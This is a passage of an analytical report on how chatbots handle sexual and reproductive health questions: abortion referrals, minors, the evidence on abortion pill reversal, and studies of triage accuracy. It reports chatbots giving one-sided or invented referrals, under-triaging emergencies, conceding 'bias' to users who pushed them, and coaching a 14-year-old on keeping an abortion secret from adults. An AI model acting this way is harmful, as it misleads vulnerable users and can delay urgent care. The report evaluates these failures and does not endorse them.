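Meta appears to be stricter about abortion. Catholic World Report's *Meta blocks AI chatbot from discussing abortion with minors* covers leaked company documents on the subject. A spokesperson replied that Meta's AI tools give teenagers "factual information on sexual health but refrain from offering advice or opinions". That distinction is easy to apply to "How do abortion pills work?" but much harder to apply to "I'm 15 and pregnant, and my state bans abortion. Where can I go?", because giving her the address of a clinic is both factual information and a kind of advice.

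Other critics think the limits are too loose. Oregon Right to Life's *AI Chatbot Directs Kids to Planned Parenthood* objects to replies from "Good Rudi", a character in the chatbot Grok that critics say appeals to young children. Planned Parenthood is the largest abortion provider in the United States. Lawmakers have often worried about a different danger. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, deals with companionship and with emotional and relational harms to minors. A ban on romantic role play addresses those harms without affecting health questions, which a broader ban on discussing sex with minors would also block.

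### Whether chatbots should answer teenagers' questions about sex

Blocking answers does the most harm to teenagers who have few other places to ask. For example, a 15-year-old girl might feel burning when she urinates after having unprotected sex. Her school taught her nothing about STIs, and she assumes that a clinic would call her mother. A chatbot could tell her that every US state lets minors consent to STI testing themselves, though some set a minimum age. If it refuses to answer, she is less likely to find out how to get tested for an infection she may already have.

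Action Canada wants comprehensive sex education for all students and recommends human-made resources over chatbots. Good lessons would probably have served the girl better, since they would have taught her about chlamydia before she needed to ask, but schools can't introduce them in time to help her tonight.

Many parents think they should decide when and how their children learn about sex. They may consider an answer about anal sex wrong for a 13-year-old even if it is accurate. They may also want their child to hear about abortion or sex before marriage from someone who shares the family's beliefs. When a child uses a chatbot in private, parents can't add anything because they don't know the conversation took place.

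A clinician could also object that a chatbot may miss signs of abuse. If a 14-year-old tells a nurse that she may have chlamydia, the nurse can ask who her partner is and whether she wanted to have sex. The answers may reveal abuse, which nurses in the United States must report. A chatbot might explain the treatment correctly without learning that her partner is 25.

This second objection is more about how a chatbot should answer than whether it should. The chatbot could explain where to get tested, ask the girl if anyone is pressuring her, and give her the number of a confidential helpline. Refusing to answer would not uncover the abuse. The parents' objection is harder to meet, because better wording won't satisfy someone who thinks the conversation shouldn't happen. A rule that suits a 13-year-old may also leave a 17-year-old without information she could legally get from a clinic.

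### A test of five chatbots on abortion pills

Abortion is the hardest topic for a chatbot to answer directly, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”*, a report by the US watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, tested free, logged-out versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode in August 2025. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each product whether a woman can reverse an abortion pill's effects and whether she can still change her mind after taking mifepristone. A medication abortion normally involves mifepristone followed by a second drug, misoprostol.

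Seven of the ten answers, including at least one from each of the five products, gave the number of a hotline run by Heartbeat International, a Christian anti-abortion organisation. The hotline promotes "abortion pill reversal", a disputed hormone treatment meant to stop an abortion after the woman has taken the first drug. Five of the seven answers gave no other phone number, and the three answers that left out the hotline gave no number at all. Some of the five also told the woman to contact a doctor, but the hotline was the only contact she could call straight away.

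The answers differed in how much they disclosed. Google's nearly 300-word reply mentioned once, around the middle, that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) doesn't support the treatment. When asked about changing one's mind, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave the hotline's number without mentioning any controversy. Meta AI listed the number under the "National Association of Abortion Reversal", which doesn't exist. It also gave a number for the National Abortion Federation, a real organisation that supports abortion, without explaining why the two might give different advice.

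Campaign for Accountability isn't neutral. Its report says abortion opponents may be "a coordinated group of ideologues" and repeatedly calls the hotline biased. But anyone can check whether an answer contains a phone number, so the organization's views are unlikely to have affected the main counts. The small number of answers is a bigger limitation. The researchers asked each product each question only once, and chatbots often answer differently when asked again. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) reported that chatbots were "routinely" steering users to the hotline, but ten answers are too few to establish that.

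The report's likely explanation is that promoters have published much more about the treatment than medical organisations have. In one study, about 30% of 1,825 crisis pregnancy center websites (roughly 550) advertised it, while medical organisations have published only a few pages about it. Abortion opponents usually run these centers, which offer pregnancy tests, counselling and practical help, but not abortions. The phrase "abortion pill reversal" also comes from the treatment's promoters, so a chatbot that searches the web for those words is likely to find their pages first. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and at least two products gave the hotline's number in answer to the question about changing one's mind, even though that question doesn't contain the phrase.

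### Whether progesterone can stop a medication abortion

Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. Misoprostol then makes the uterus contract and expel the pregnancy. Supporters of reversal believe that a woman who has taken only mifepristone can overcome the block with large doses of progesterone. George Delgado, a doctor who opposes abortion, reported in 2012 that four of six women treated this way had carried their pregnancies to term. In 2018 he published a series of 754 patients and reported a success rate of 48%.

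The dispute is largely about how many of these pregnancies would have continued without progesterone, since mifepristone often fails when taken without misoprostol. Delgado compared the 48% with a survival rate of about 25% in older studies. Critics point to studies in which nearly half of pregnancies continued without progesterone. The treatment might nearly double a woman's chance of staying pregnant if the true rate is 25%, but it may do nothing if the rate is close to 50%.

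Delgado's series can't settle the question because it had no comparison group and included only women whose scans showed a living embryo after they had taken mifepristone. Suppose 100 women take mifepristone and 30 of the pregnancies would survive without further treatment. A day later, scans find 60 living embryos, including those 30. If doctors give all 60 women progesterone and it has no effect, 30 will still give birth. Progesterone will appear to have a 50% success rate, although 30% of all 100 pregnancies would have survived without it.

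A randomised trial published in 2020 could have provided better evidence, but the researchers stopped it early after three of the first 12 women bled so heavily that they went to hospital by ambulance. Two of the three had received a placebo and one progesterone. Four of five pregnancies in the progesterone group were continuing after two weeks, compared with two of five in the placebo group. Supporters cite this difference, but chance could easily produce it in such small groups.

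A 2023 review concluded, mostly from poor-quality studies, that pregnancies weren't significantly more likely to continue when progesterone followed mifepristone than after mifepristone alone. This leaves the treatment unproven but doesn't rule out an effect. Campaign for Accountability goes further and calls it unsafe. The trial's bleeding cases are weak evidence for that, because most occurred without progesterone, and the group acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the danger may come from skipping misoprostol.

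ACOG calls the treatment unproven and not supported by science. It advises that a woman who changes her mind after mifepristone "should be monitored expectantly", meaning that doctors check on the pregnancy but give no drug to save it. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists tells her to call the doctor who prescribed the pill. A direct answer to the second test question would therefore be that she can change her mind, that the pregnancy may or may not continue, and that she should phone her prescriber immediately and get emergency help if she bleeds heavily. Only one of the ten answers, from Grok, mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone.

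*Can you legally 'reverse' an abortion?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that California sued Heartbeat and a chain of anti-abortion clinics in 2023, accusing them of falsely advertising the treatment, and is seeking $20 million in penalties. The defendants say that thousands of women had healthy children after using their services. They also argue that the state can't prove anyone was harmed, that advertising law doesn't cover a free service, and that the First Amendment protects what they say. The judge had heard six weeks of arguments by September 2026 but had not ruled. The births the defendants cite don't show that progesterone worked, for the same reason that Delgado's series doesn't. A win on free speech would settle what Heartbeat may legally say about the treatment, but not whether a chatbot should recommend it.

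### What newer models do

Journalists tested newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok between February and April 2026. They invented three women with unwanted pregnancies, aged 16, 28 and 36, and asked each chatbot seven questions for each woman in German, English and Italian, for a total of 252 questions in 36 conversations (Chernobylskaya, 2026, *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert*). Dotto (2026), in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*, says ChatGPT's answer to the 16-year-old confidently mixed material from clinics, campaign groups and an anti-abortion service without telling her which was which.

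The chatbots' first replies were sympathetic and mostly correct, but problems appeared later, especially when the women asked about other people's experiences of abortion. *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister* (Moore, 2026) reports that at least one in four queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website. Profemina, a counselling service with ties to Heartbeat, appeared in about 17% of replies. *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* (2026), from the abortion-rights newsletter Abortion, Every Day, adds that all four chatbots cited at least one such group. The journalists didn't repeat the questions about reversal, so their test doesn't show whether newer models still give the hotline's number.

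The clearest practical failure concerned German law. A woman in Germany who wants an abortion under the usual rules must attend counselling, obtain a certificate and then wait three days. Caritas, a Catholic charity, offers counselling but stopped issuing the certificate in 2002. In 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbots listed Caritas alongside services that do issue it. Whatever her view of abortion, a woman who waited a week for a Caritas appointment would have to start again elsewhere to get the certificate.

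Sixty-eight members of the European Parliament have since asked the European Commission whether such referrals pose a "systemic risk" under EU law. InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reports that ADF International, a Christian legal group, called the request an attempt at censorship. Andrea Trudden of Heartbeat said the critics were simply unhappy that pregnancy centers appeared in the answers. The article also describes a small test in October 2026 in which The Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, asked ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini what to do about an unwanted pregnancy. All four mentioned continuing it, adoption and abortion. This fits the journalists' finding that first replies were mostly sound, but a single opening question can't reveal the problems they found later in the conversations.

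### Complaints from abortion opponents

Abortion opponents, by contrast, complain that chatbots favour abortion providers. In March 2025 the conservative group MRC Free Speech America asked ChatGPT, Meta AI, Gemini and Grok what crisis pregnancy centers are and where to find them. Three of the four recommended Planned Parenthood or used it as a source. When the group asked ChatGPT to find a center, it warned about such places and gave the address of the nearest Planned Parenthood instead. It gave the centers' details only after a follow-up question.

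Some of this complaint is valid whatever one thinks of abortion. Planned Parenthood provides abortions and campaigns against crisis pregnancy centers, so a chatbot shouldn't call it an unbiased source about them. Referring someone to an abortion provider when they asked for a crisis pregnancy center also doesn't answer them directly. Abortion-rights groups describe the opposite problem. If/When/How, which offers legal help, and two partner groups asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Texas, and it recommended a crisis pregnancy center.

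The warnings about the centers differ because a woman may need to know what a center can't do. In 2023 a woman in Massachusetts sued a center that had failed to detect her ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the uterus and can be fatal. She had needed emergency surgery for internal bleeding, and the center later settled. MRC Free Speech America counters that 97% of the centers' clients reported a positive experience, citing the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group. But someone who came for free nappies could have a positive experience without knowing whether the center could recognise an ectopic pregnancy.

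The group also pressed the chatbots to admit bias. Meta AI said it shouldn't have called Planned Parenthood unbiased, and ChatGPT said it wouldn't mention the organization in such answers again. These admissions are poor evidence of bias because chatbots tend to agree with users who push them. ChatGPT's statement in one conversation also doesn't change how it answers other users.

Le Mahieu (2025) makes a more serious complaint in *Read ChatGPT's Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion*, which reports a test by The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Its staff gave GPT-4o the scenario of a 14-year-old who wanted an abortion without her parents' knowledge in Tennessee, where abortion is illegal in almost all cases. ChatGPT gave detailed advice on getting pills and hiding the abortion, and discouraged her from visiting a crisis pregnancy center. It also told her to talk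 to a trusted adult or a professional, and warned that ordering pills without medical guidance could put her at risk. Le Mahieu quotes selected replies and doesn't print the full prompts, so it is hard to judge how much the tester led the chatbot.

People who want parents involved will see this as a chatbot helping a child deceive the people responsible for her. People who think she should be able to decide for herself may reply that some girls face violence if their parents find out, and that in some cases a relative caused the pregnancy. ChatGPT couldn't tell which situation she was in. Both sides have reason to worry about advice that keeps her away from all the adults who could help her, since secrecy can also protect an abuser. A safer reply might ask whether she is in danger and refer her to a doctor or a confidential helpline, without coaching her on secrecy, though many parents would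 still object to it.

### Which of these problems an accuracy score can detect

| Problem | Example | Can an accuracy score detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | Meta AI's invented association | Yes, if someone checks the name |
| Wrong or outdated law | Telling a woman in Louisiana that she can't get an abortion in any other state | Yes, if the reference answer is current and covers her state |
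| One-sided referral | A correct number for a hotline that promotes an unproven treatment | Usually not, because the number is correct |
| Dispute over values | Whether to help a 14-year-old keep an abortion from her parents | No |

Chatbots can misinterpret a single word about abortion law, and the resulting error can be easy to miss. Amy Merrill of Plan C, which provides information about abortion pills, told Salon in *AI's abortion misinformation problem* that some AI tools take "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that nobody there can get an abortion in any form. Yet women in states with bans travel elsewhere or receive pills by mail. Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute gave the example of a woman in Louisiana who could still get an abortion in Florida or Georgia before six weeks of pregnancy. If a chatbot's mistake delays her by a few days, she may miss that limit and have to travel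 much further.

Researchers can test for such mistakes by comparing answers with the law in force on a given date. One pilot study, *Can an LLM tell me if I can*, put six prompts about abortion law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to ChatGPT and Gemini and examined how wording affected whether the answers were correct, complete and consistent. The scoring has to be updated for new laws and court rulings, which may make a correct answer wrong within months.

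A chatbot's answers can score well on accuracy and still omit relevant facts. In a study of GPT-3.5 cited by Campaign for Accountability, experts judged 65% of its answers about abortion acceptable but only 8% complete. A completeness score could detect the missing fact about Caritas and the certificate, but only if the reference answer included it. The same applies to pills by mail, which Gemini did not mention when If/When/How asked it how to get an abortion in a state with a ban.

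One-sided referrals require a different test. A researcher could ask a chatbot many times for an abortion clinic and equally often for a crisis pregnancy center, then count how often it provides what was requested. The researcher could also check whether the chatbot explains who runs each place and what services that place doesn't offer. People who disagree about abortion could accept the same scoring, since it would penalise the chatbot both for recommending a crisis pregnancy center to someone seeking an abortion and for recommending Planned Parenthood to someone seeking a crisis pregnancy center.

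## What is lost when no clinician checks the advice

The sixth premise of the argument for chatbots is that the answer is adequate without a clinician. Whether that is true depends on whether the person wants general information, advice or a diagnosis. General information, such as the fact that syphilis sores are usually painless, is the same for everybody. Advice applies such information to one person, taking account of when she had sex or what medicines she takes. A diagnosis names the person's condition, which for many SRH complaints requires a test.

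The wording of a question often doesn't show which of these the person needs, as when the man with the sore asks only what syphilis looks like. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists low-stakes tasks that chatbots can help with, such as explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. People who use a chatbot in these ways usually see a doctor as well, whereas the sixth premise concerns people who don't.

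### What a clinician adds

| What the person wants | Example | What a clinician adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General information | "How does emergency contraception work?" | Often little, apart from asking why the person wants to know |
| Advice for one person | "Which emergency contraceptive should I take?" | Medical history, follow-up questions, a prescription, and a chance to notice coercion or abuse |
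| A diagnosis | "Is this sore syphilis?" | An examination, laboratory tests, treatment and a repeat visit |

Medical history matters most when a treatment is safe for most people but not for everyone. A woman who asks a chatbot about the combined pill may not mention that she sees flashing lights before her migraines, because she doesn't know that these migraines and the pill both raise the risk of a stroke. A clinician would normally ask about migraines and measure her blood pressure before prescribing the pill. Maurya and colleagues found that chatbots are unreliable at handling contraindications, the reasons why someone shouldn't have a treatment. Across the 22 models in their women's health benchmark, the share of replies that dealt with contraindications properly ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%, while the share that recognised urgency ranged from 88.7% to 100%.

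Clinicians can also notice things that a patient doesn't say. A nurse may see a bruise or realise that a boyfriend is answering for his girlfriend, and can ask him to wait outside. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built for pregnant women in India that checks for signs of domestic violence and responds with text written by experts. But its only evidence is the woman's messages, and her husband may be reading them. Clinicians miss a lot of abuse too, partly because, as Levy and colleagues found, many survivors avoid telling them about it.

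Clinicians are also responsible for their errors. A doctor who carelessly misses an ectopic pregnancy may lose a malpractice case or even a licence, so doctors have a good reason to check. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That disclaimer may not protect the company in court, but a harmed user would have to argue a much less familiar kind of case than a patient suing a doctor.

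### Pelvic pain after a missed period

Suppose a woman whose period is eight days late asks a chatbot, "Cramps on my lower left side since yesterday, what can I take?" She doesn't mention the late period. Ibuprofen would be reasonable advice for period pain, but her pain could come from an ectopic pregnancy. Between one and two in every hundred pregnancies are ectopic. They are usually in a fallopian tube, which can burst and cause fatal bleeding.

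The advice depends on the answer to "When was your last normal period, and have you taken a pregnancy test?" The word "normal" matters because an ectopic pregnancy can cause light bleeding that a woman mistakes for a period. Asking only whether she thinks she is pregnant isn't enough. A woman with an intrauterine device (IUD) may be sure that she isn't, and she is probably right, but any pregnancy she does have is more likely than usual to be ectopic.

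No guideline gives a safe number of hours to wait for a woman who may have an ectopic pregnancy. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises immediate referral for a woman with a positive pregnancy test, pain, and tenderness in the abdomen or pelvis. Women who are unstable or have worrying pain or bleeding should go straight to an emergency department. A chatbot can't check for tenderness, so it should urge any woman with pain and a positive test to get medical help immediately. A clinic can then look for the pregnancy with ultrasound and measure a pregnancy hormone in her blood, often twice, 48 hours apart. Doctors can treat many ectopic pregnancies with a drug if they find them early enough.

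If the chatbot never asks a woman in pain about her period, she may take ibuprofen and feel better for a while. She might not find out that she is pregnant until she collapses.

### A possible exposure to HIV

A man has anal sex at 11 p.m. on Friday, and the condom breaks. At 9 a.m. on Monday he asks a chatbot, "How long after sex can an HIV test pick it up?" The chatbot correctly replies that a laboratory test on blood from a vein can usually detect the virus 18 to 45 days after exposure. He sets a calendar reminder for the following month.

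He needed to hear about post-exposure prophylaxis (PEP), a 28-day course of drugs that can stop HIV from establishing itself. CDC's 2025 guidelines recommend starting it as soon as possible and no later than 72 hours after exposure. When he asked, 58 hours had passed, so he had 14 hours left. Asking him when he had sex would have shown that he needed to go urgently to a clinic or emergency department, as well as get advice about testing.

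Whether he should take PEP also depends on his partner. CDC recommends it after a risky exposure to someone who has HIV, unless treatment is known to have kept the partner's virus suppressed. If he doesn't know his partner's status, a clinician decides case by case. The clinician also tests him for HIV and hepatitis B and checks his kidneys, but gives the first dose without waiting for the results. His risk from this one exposure is probably low, even if his partner has untreated HIV, but after 72 hours he can no longer start PEP and can only wait and get tested.

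### Emergency contraception

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at 9 a.m. on Thursday which morning-after pill to buy. She had unprotected sex at 11 p.m. on Sunday, 82 hours earlier. The CDC's 2024 recommendations allow levonorgestrel pills, ulipristal pills or a copper IUD up to five days after sex, but levonorgestrel becomes less effective after three days. If the chatbot prompts her to say when she had sex, it can tell her that ulipristal, which requires a prescription in the United States, would probably work better than levonorgestrel.

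Asking which medicines she takes could change the advice again. She takes carbamazepine for epilepsy, which makes the liver break down both pills faster, so either may fail. The herbal remedy St John's wort has a similar effect, and many people wouldn't think to mention it. A copper IUD is the most effective method and works regardless of these drugs, but a trained clinician has to insert it. Her five days end at 11 p.m. on Friday, so in practice she has to find a clinic with an appointment on the day she asks or the day after.

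If the chatbot asks neither question, she will probably buy levonorgestrel and think she has dealt with the problem. By the time she misses a period, it will be too late for the IUD to work as emergency contraception.

A chatbot could ask all the questions in these three cases, and some often would. But nurses in a sexual health clinic usually have a form that reminds them to ask every time, whereas a chatbot may reply differently to the same message on another day.

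### A genital sore

Asking the man with the sore more questions isn't enough. CDC's STI treatment guidelines warn that diagnoses of genital sores based only on history and examination are often wrong, so everyone with a genital sore should be tested for syphilis and herpes. A syphilis sore can hurt, and herpes can look like a single scratch. Even a doctor who examines the sore can't reliably identify it without tests, so a chatbot can't do so from the words "small bump". A photo would help, but the chatbot would still have less information than the doctor.

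His answers can still change how likely syphilis is. Syphilis sores usually appear about three weeks after infection, which matches when he was with his other partner. A different answer would make syphilis less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

The chatbot's best reply is therefore to tell him to get tested, but blood tests for syphilis can be negative when a sore has only just appeared. A clinician who strongly suspects the disease can inject penicillin at the first visit and repeat the test later. The clinic can also help him tell his girlfriend, and can ask whether she is pregnant, because syphilis can kill a foetus. If he orders a test online on the chatbot's advice, he may take one early negative result as proof that the sore was an ingrown hair.

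### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of whether a chatbot recognises urgency is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February. The researchers tested OpenAI's health product from 9 to 11 January, within days of its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood results and one without. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the chatbot's judgment (such as a friend playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 16 variants of each version, or 960 prompts in all.

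Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. If it would normally ask questions, it had to choose anyway. Three physicians had decided on the correct levels beforehand. Half the prompts had a single correct answer:

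| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Press coverage focused on ChatGPT Health's 51.6% rate of under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than is needed. That rate comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it got all 128 responses right. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate was 17% (33 of 192).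 Both figures depend on how many hard and easy cases the researchers included, so neither is a general rate for emergencies.

The asthma result is probably more relevant to an ectopic pregnancy than the stroke result. A woman with an ectopic pregnancy may have only mild pain before the tube bursts, so her current symptoms can understate the danger. ChatGPT Health seems to have misjudged the asthma attack by relying on current symptoms in a similar way. One of its explanations reassured the patient that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" because she could still speak in full sentences. However, none of the scenarios involved gynaecology or early pregnancy. The closest was appendicitis, with pain in the lower right abdomen, which in a woman can resemble an ectopic pregnancy.

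A reviewer objected in the paper's peer review file that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. This objection is less convincing for sexual and reproductive health, because a woman who mistakes an emergency for period cramps doesn't know she needs an ambulance. Mittal and colleagues make a related point about health chatbots in poorer countries, where an emergency can surface during a routine conversation.

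ChatGPT Health also often made the opposite mistake. Of the people who could have stayed at home, it sent 95% to a doctor when their message contained no measurements. Most people who ask about a sore or a late period have no measurements to give. Unnecessary visits take time and money and may upset someone who is ashamed, but they are usually less dangerous than a missed emergency.

### The reply to the test

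OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British magazine for family doctors, that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made the same objection in March and tested it in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They ran 17 scenarios of their own on five models: GPT-5.2, two versions of Claude and two of Gemini. In one condition, the models had to pick a letter under rules like those in the original test. In the other, they could answer freely, and the messages were worded as a patient might write them.

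Natural messages raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points before rounding. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a loss of 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time. For asthma described in everyday language, accuracy rose from 48% to 80%.

A further experiment isolated the effect of the letters. The researchers gave each model the same asthma case 25 times with the four choices and 25 times without them:

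| Model | Recommended emergency care when it had to pick a letter | Recommended it in free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

This is strong evidence that a multiple-choice format can make some models look much more dangerous than they are. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, so their results don't show that it is safe. The explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues published also suggest that the answer letters weren't the only problem, because those explanations told the patient with asthma to see a doctor promptly rather than go to hospital.

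The reply also has weaknesses. Two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the free-text answers, including their own. When the researchers reused the original study's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in only 9 of 16 responses, although it had never missed the condition in the researchers' own scenarios. Making the original prompts more natural improved some models' results and worsened others'. The 6.4 points cover all errors together, so we can't tell from them how many fewer emergencies the models missed.

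Even with natural messages, about three in ten recommendations were wrong. The researchers wrote those messages and allowed no further conversation. In real use, a chatbot might do better by asking questions, or worse because the patient leaves out something important. We can't tell from either team's results how often ChatGPT Health's users receive dangerous advice.

### Incomplete histories

Triage normally begins with incomplete information. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes how emergency staff often start with a brief complaint and ask only the questions that might change their assessment of its urgency. Messages too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP (Blood Pressure) patient", need a follow-up question, and *Script Gap* (2025), a study of real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies, labels them separately.

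*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) tested what happens when information is missing. The preprint, which is from outside sexual and reproductive health, used 1,000 computer-generated conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache or facial pain. A complete conversation covered 40 clinical details, and the shortest covered eight. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the conversations and made seven decisions about each patient, including how soon the patient needed care.

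Auger and Scott counted triage as unsafe if a model recommended self-care or a routine appointment for an emergency such as meningitis or a bleed around the brain. When given complete histories, GPT-5.2 did this in 7.0% of emergencies and GPT-5-mini in 9.3%. The rates rose to 42.9% and 54.8% when the models were given only a fifth of the details. Each level of detail included only about 40 emergencies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

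For triage, the models again had to choose from four options, none of which was to ask for more information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticised the same flaw in the ChatGPT Health test. But for decisions about scans and other tests, the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide. Even with 80% of the details missing, GPT-5.2 gave that answer only 13.8% of the time. This suggests that the format was only part of the problem, and that the models tended to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent.

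The result is consistent with the example of the woman with cramps who doesn't mention her late period. But it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot would fail her, because the simulation was about headaches and a doctor asked the questions. A doctor asking so little could reasonably suggest that the doctor had seen nothing alarming, which may have affected the model's answers.

### Whether triage is less safe for women

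In the headache simulation, GPT-5.2's triage was unsafe for 23.5% of women with emergencies and 7.3% of men. Auger and Scott report an odds ratio of 3.2, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio would be about 3.9. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the percentages represent only about 19 of 81 women and 4 of 55 men. The gap was smaller for GPT-5-mini and could have been due to chance. The women and men were also different simulated patients, so differences in their illnesses may explain some of the gap.

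Researchers can avoid that problem by changing only the patient's gender. When Ramaswamy and colleagues did so, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of women and 14.3% of men, a difference that chance could easily explain. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) used the same method to test five other models on emergency department cases. Changing the gender altered DeepSeek-V3.1's answer in 12% of cases, and in those cases the woman received the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Another model, Nemotron-3-Super, changed its answer in 43.8% of cases, but the man received the less urgent rating slightly more often.

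Some models, but not all, therefore seem to treat women's symptoms as less serious than men's. Researchers can't make this comparison for ectopic pregnancy because men don't have it, but a model that plays down a woman's headache might also play down her pelvic pain.

### Triage tests closer to sexual and reproductive health

Recent chatbots have done well on invented cases in gynaecology and urology. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 cases of women having treatment for gynaecological cancer. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 50 cases in Chinese, some involving testicular torsion. In torsion, a twisted cord cuts off a testicle's blood supply, and surgeons usually have about six hours to save the testicle.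 A teenage boy might well ask a chatbot about the symptoms before he tells his mother.

Real messages have proved harder to triage. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) used messages that families had sent to Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Jha and colleagues tested their own chatbot's triage on 150 labelled messages.

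| Study | Cases | System | Emergencies recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psilopatis and colleagues | 20 invented, 12 of them urgent | ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence | All |
| Cai and colleagues | 50 invented, 25 of them emergencies | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude | 93% to 100%, depending on the chatbot |
| Jha and colleagues | 150 messages | Purpose-built | 86.7% |
| Jagga and colleagues | 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a list of danger signs | 56.5% |
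| Jagga and colleagues | The same messages | The same model with clinicians' rules | 81.0% to 83.7%, depending on the design |

The invented cases were easier in several ways. Psilopatis and colleagues described each patient clearly and then asked a clinician's question, "Can this patient stay at home?" Cai and colleagues included misleading details, such as patients playing down their symptoms, but still presented complete cases. Both teams let the chatbots answer in their own words, so their results support the view that multiple-choice questions had made earlier models look worse. Even so, Cai and colleagues judged 3.1% of all responses dangerous, meaning they could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-care.

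Noora's messages were short, often mixed languages and left out context. The two clinicians who labelled them agreed on only 83%, so what counted as an emergency was also open to dispute. Newer models might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the gain from adding rules shows that much of the problem came from not telling the model how the clinicians decided.

Many of those rules, like the three cases with deadlines, depend on a second fact. For a pregnant woman, burning when she urinates becomes an emergency if she also has a fever. A baby that moves less is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. Noora has each patient's due date or stage of pregnancy on file, and its nurses can overrule the software, but a woman who asks a general-purpose chatbot may have neither safeguard.

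The difficult cases collected by Gruber and colleagues, who describe missed urgency as a problem for all 13 models they tested, point to the same weakness. Only nine of the 96 questions were about urgency, however. None of these studies tests how a general-purpose chatbot responds when a woman with cramps and a late period asks about them in her own words.

Clinicians also make triage errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which staff chose the wrong level for 32.2% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. That 3.3% is not comparable with the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, because the first is a share of all patients and the second a share of emergencies. A closer comparison is with the 9.0% that ChatGPT Health under-triaged among all prompts with a single correct answer. This comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers chose the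 mix of cases and the hospital staff could see their patients and measure their pulse.

### Individual incidents and lawsuits

Published cases show how harm can happen. In 2024, doctors in Switzerland described a man who had double vision after a heart procedure. He found ChatGPT's explanation reassuring and delayed going to hospital. Doctors there concluded that he had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported that a man had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, then became paranoid and hallucinated. They didn't have his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and didn't ask why they wanted to know. They thought a doctor would have asked.

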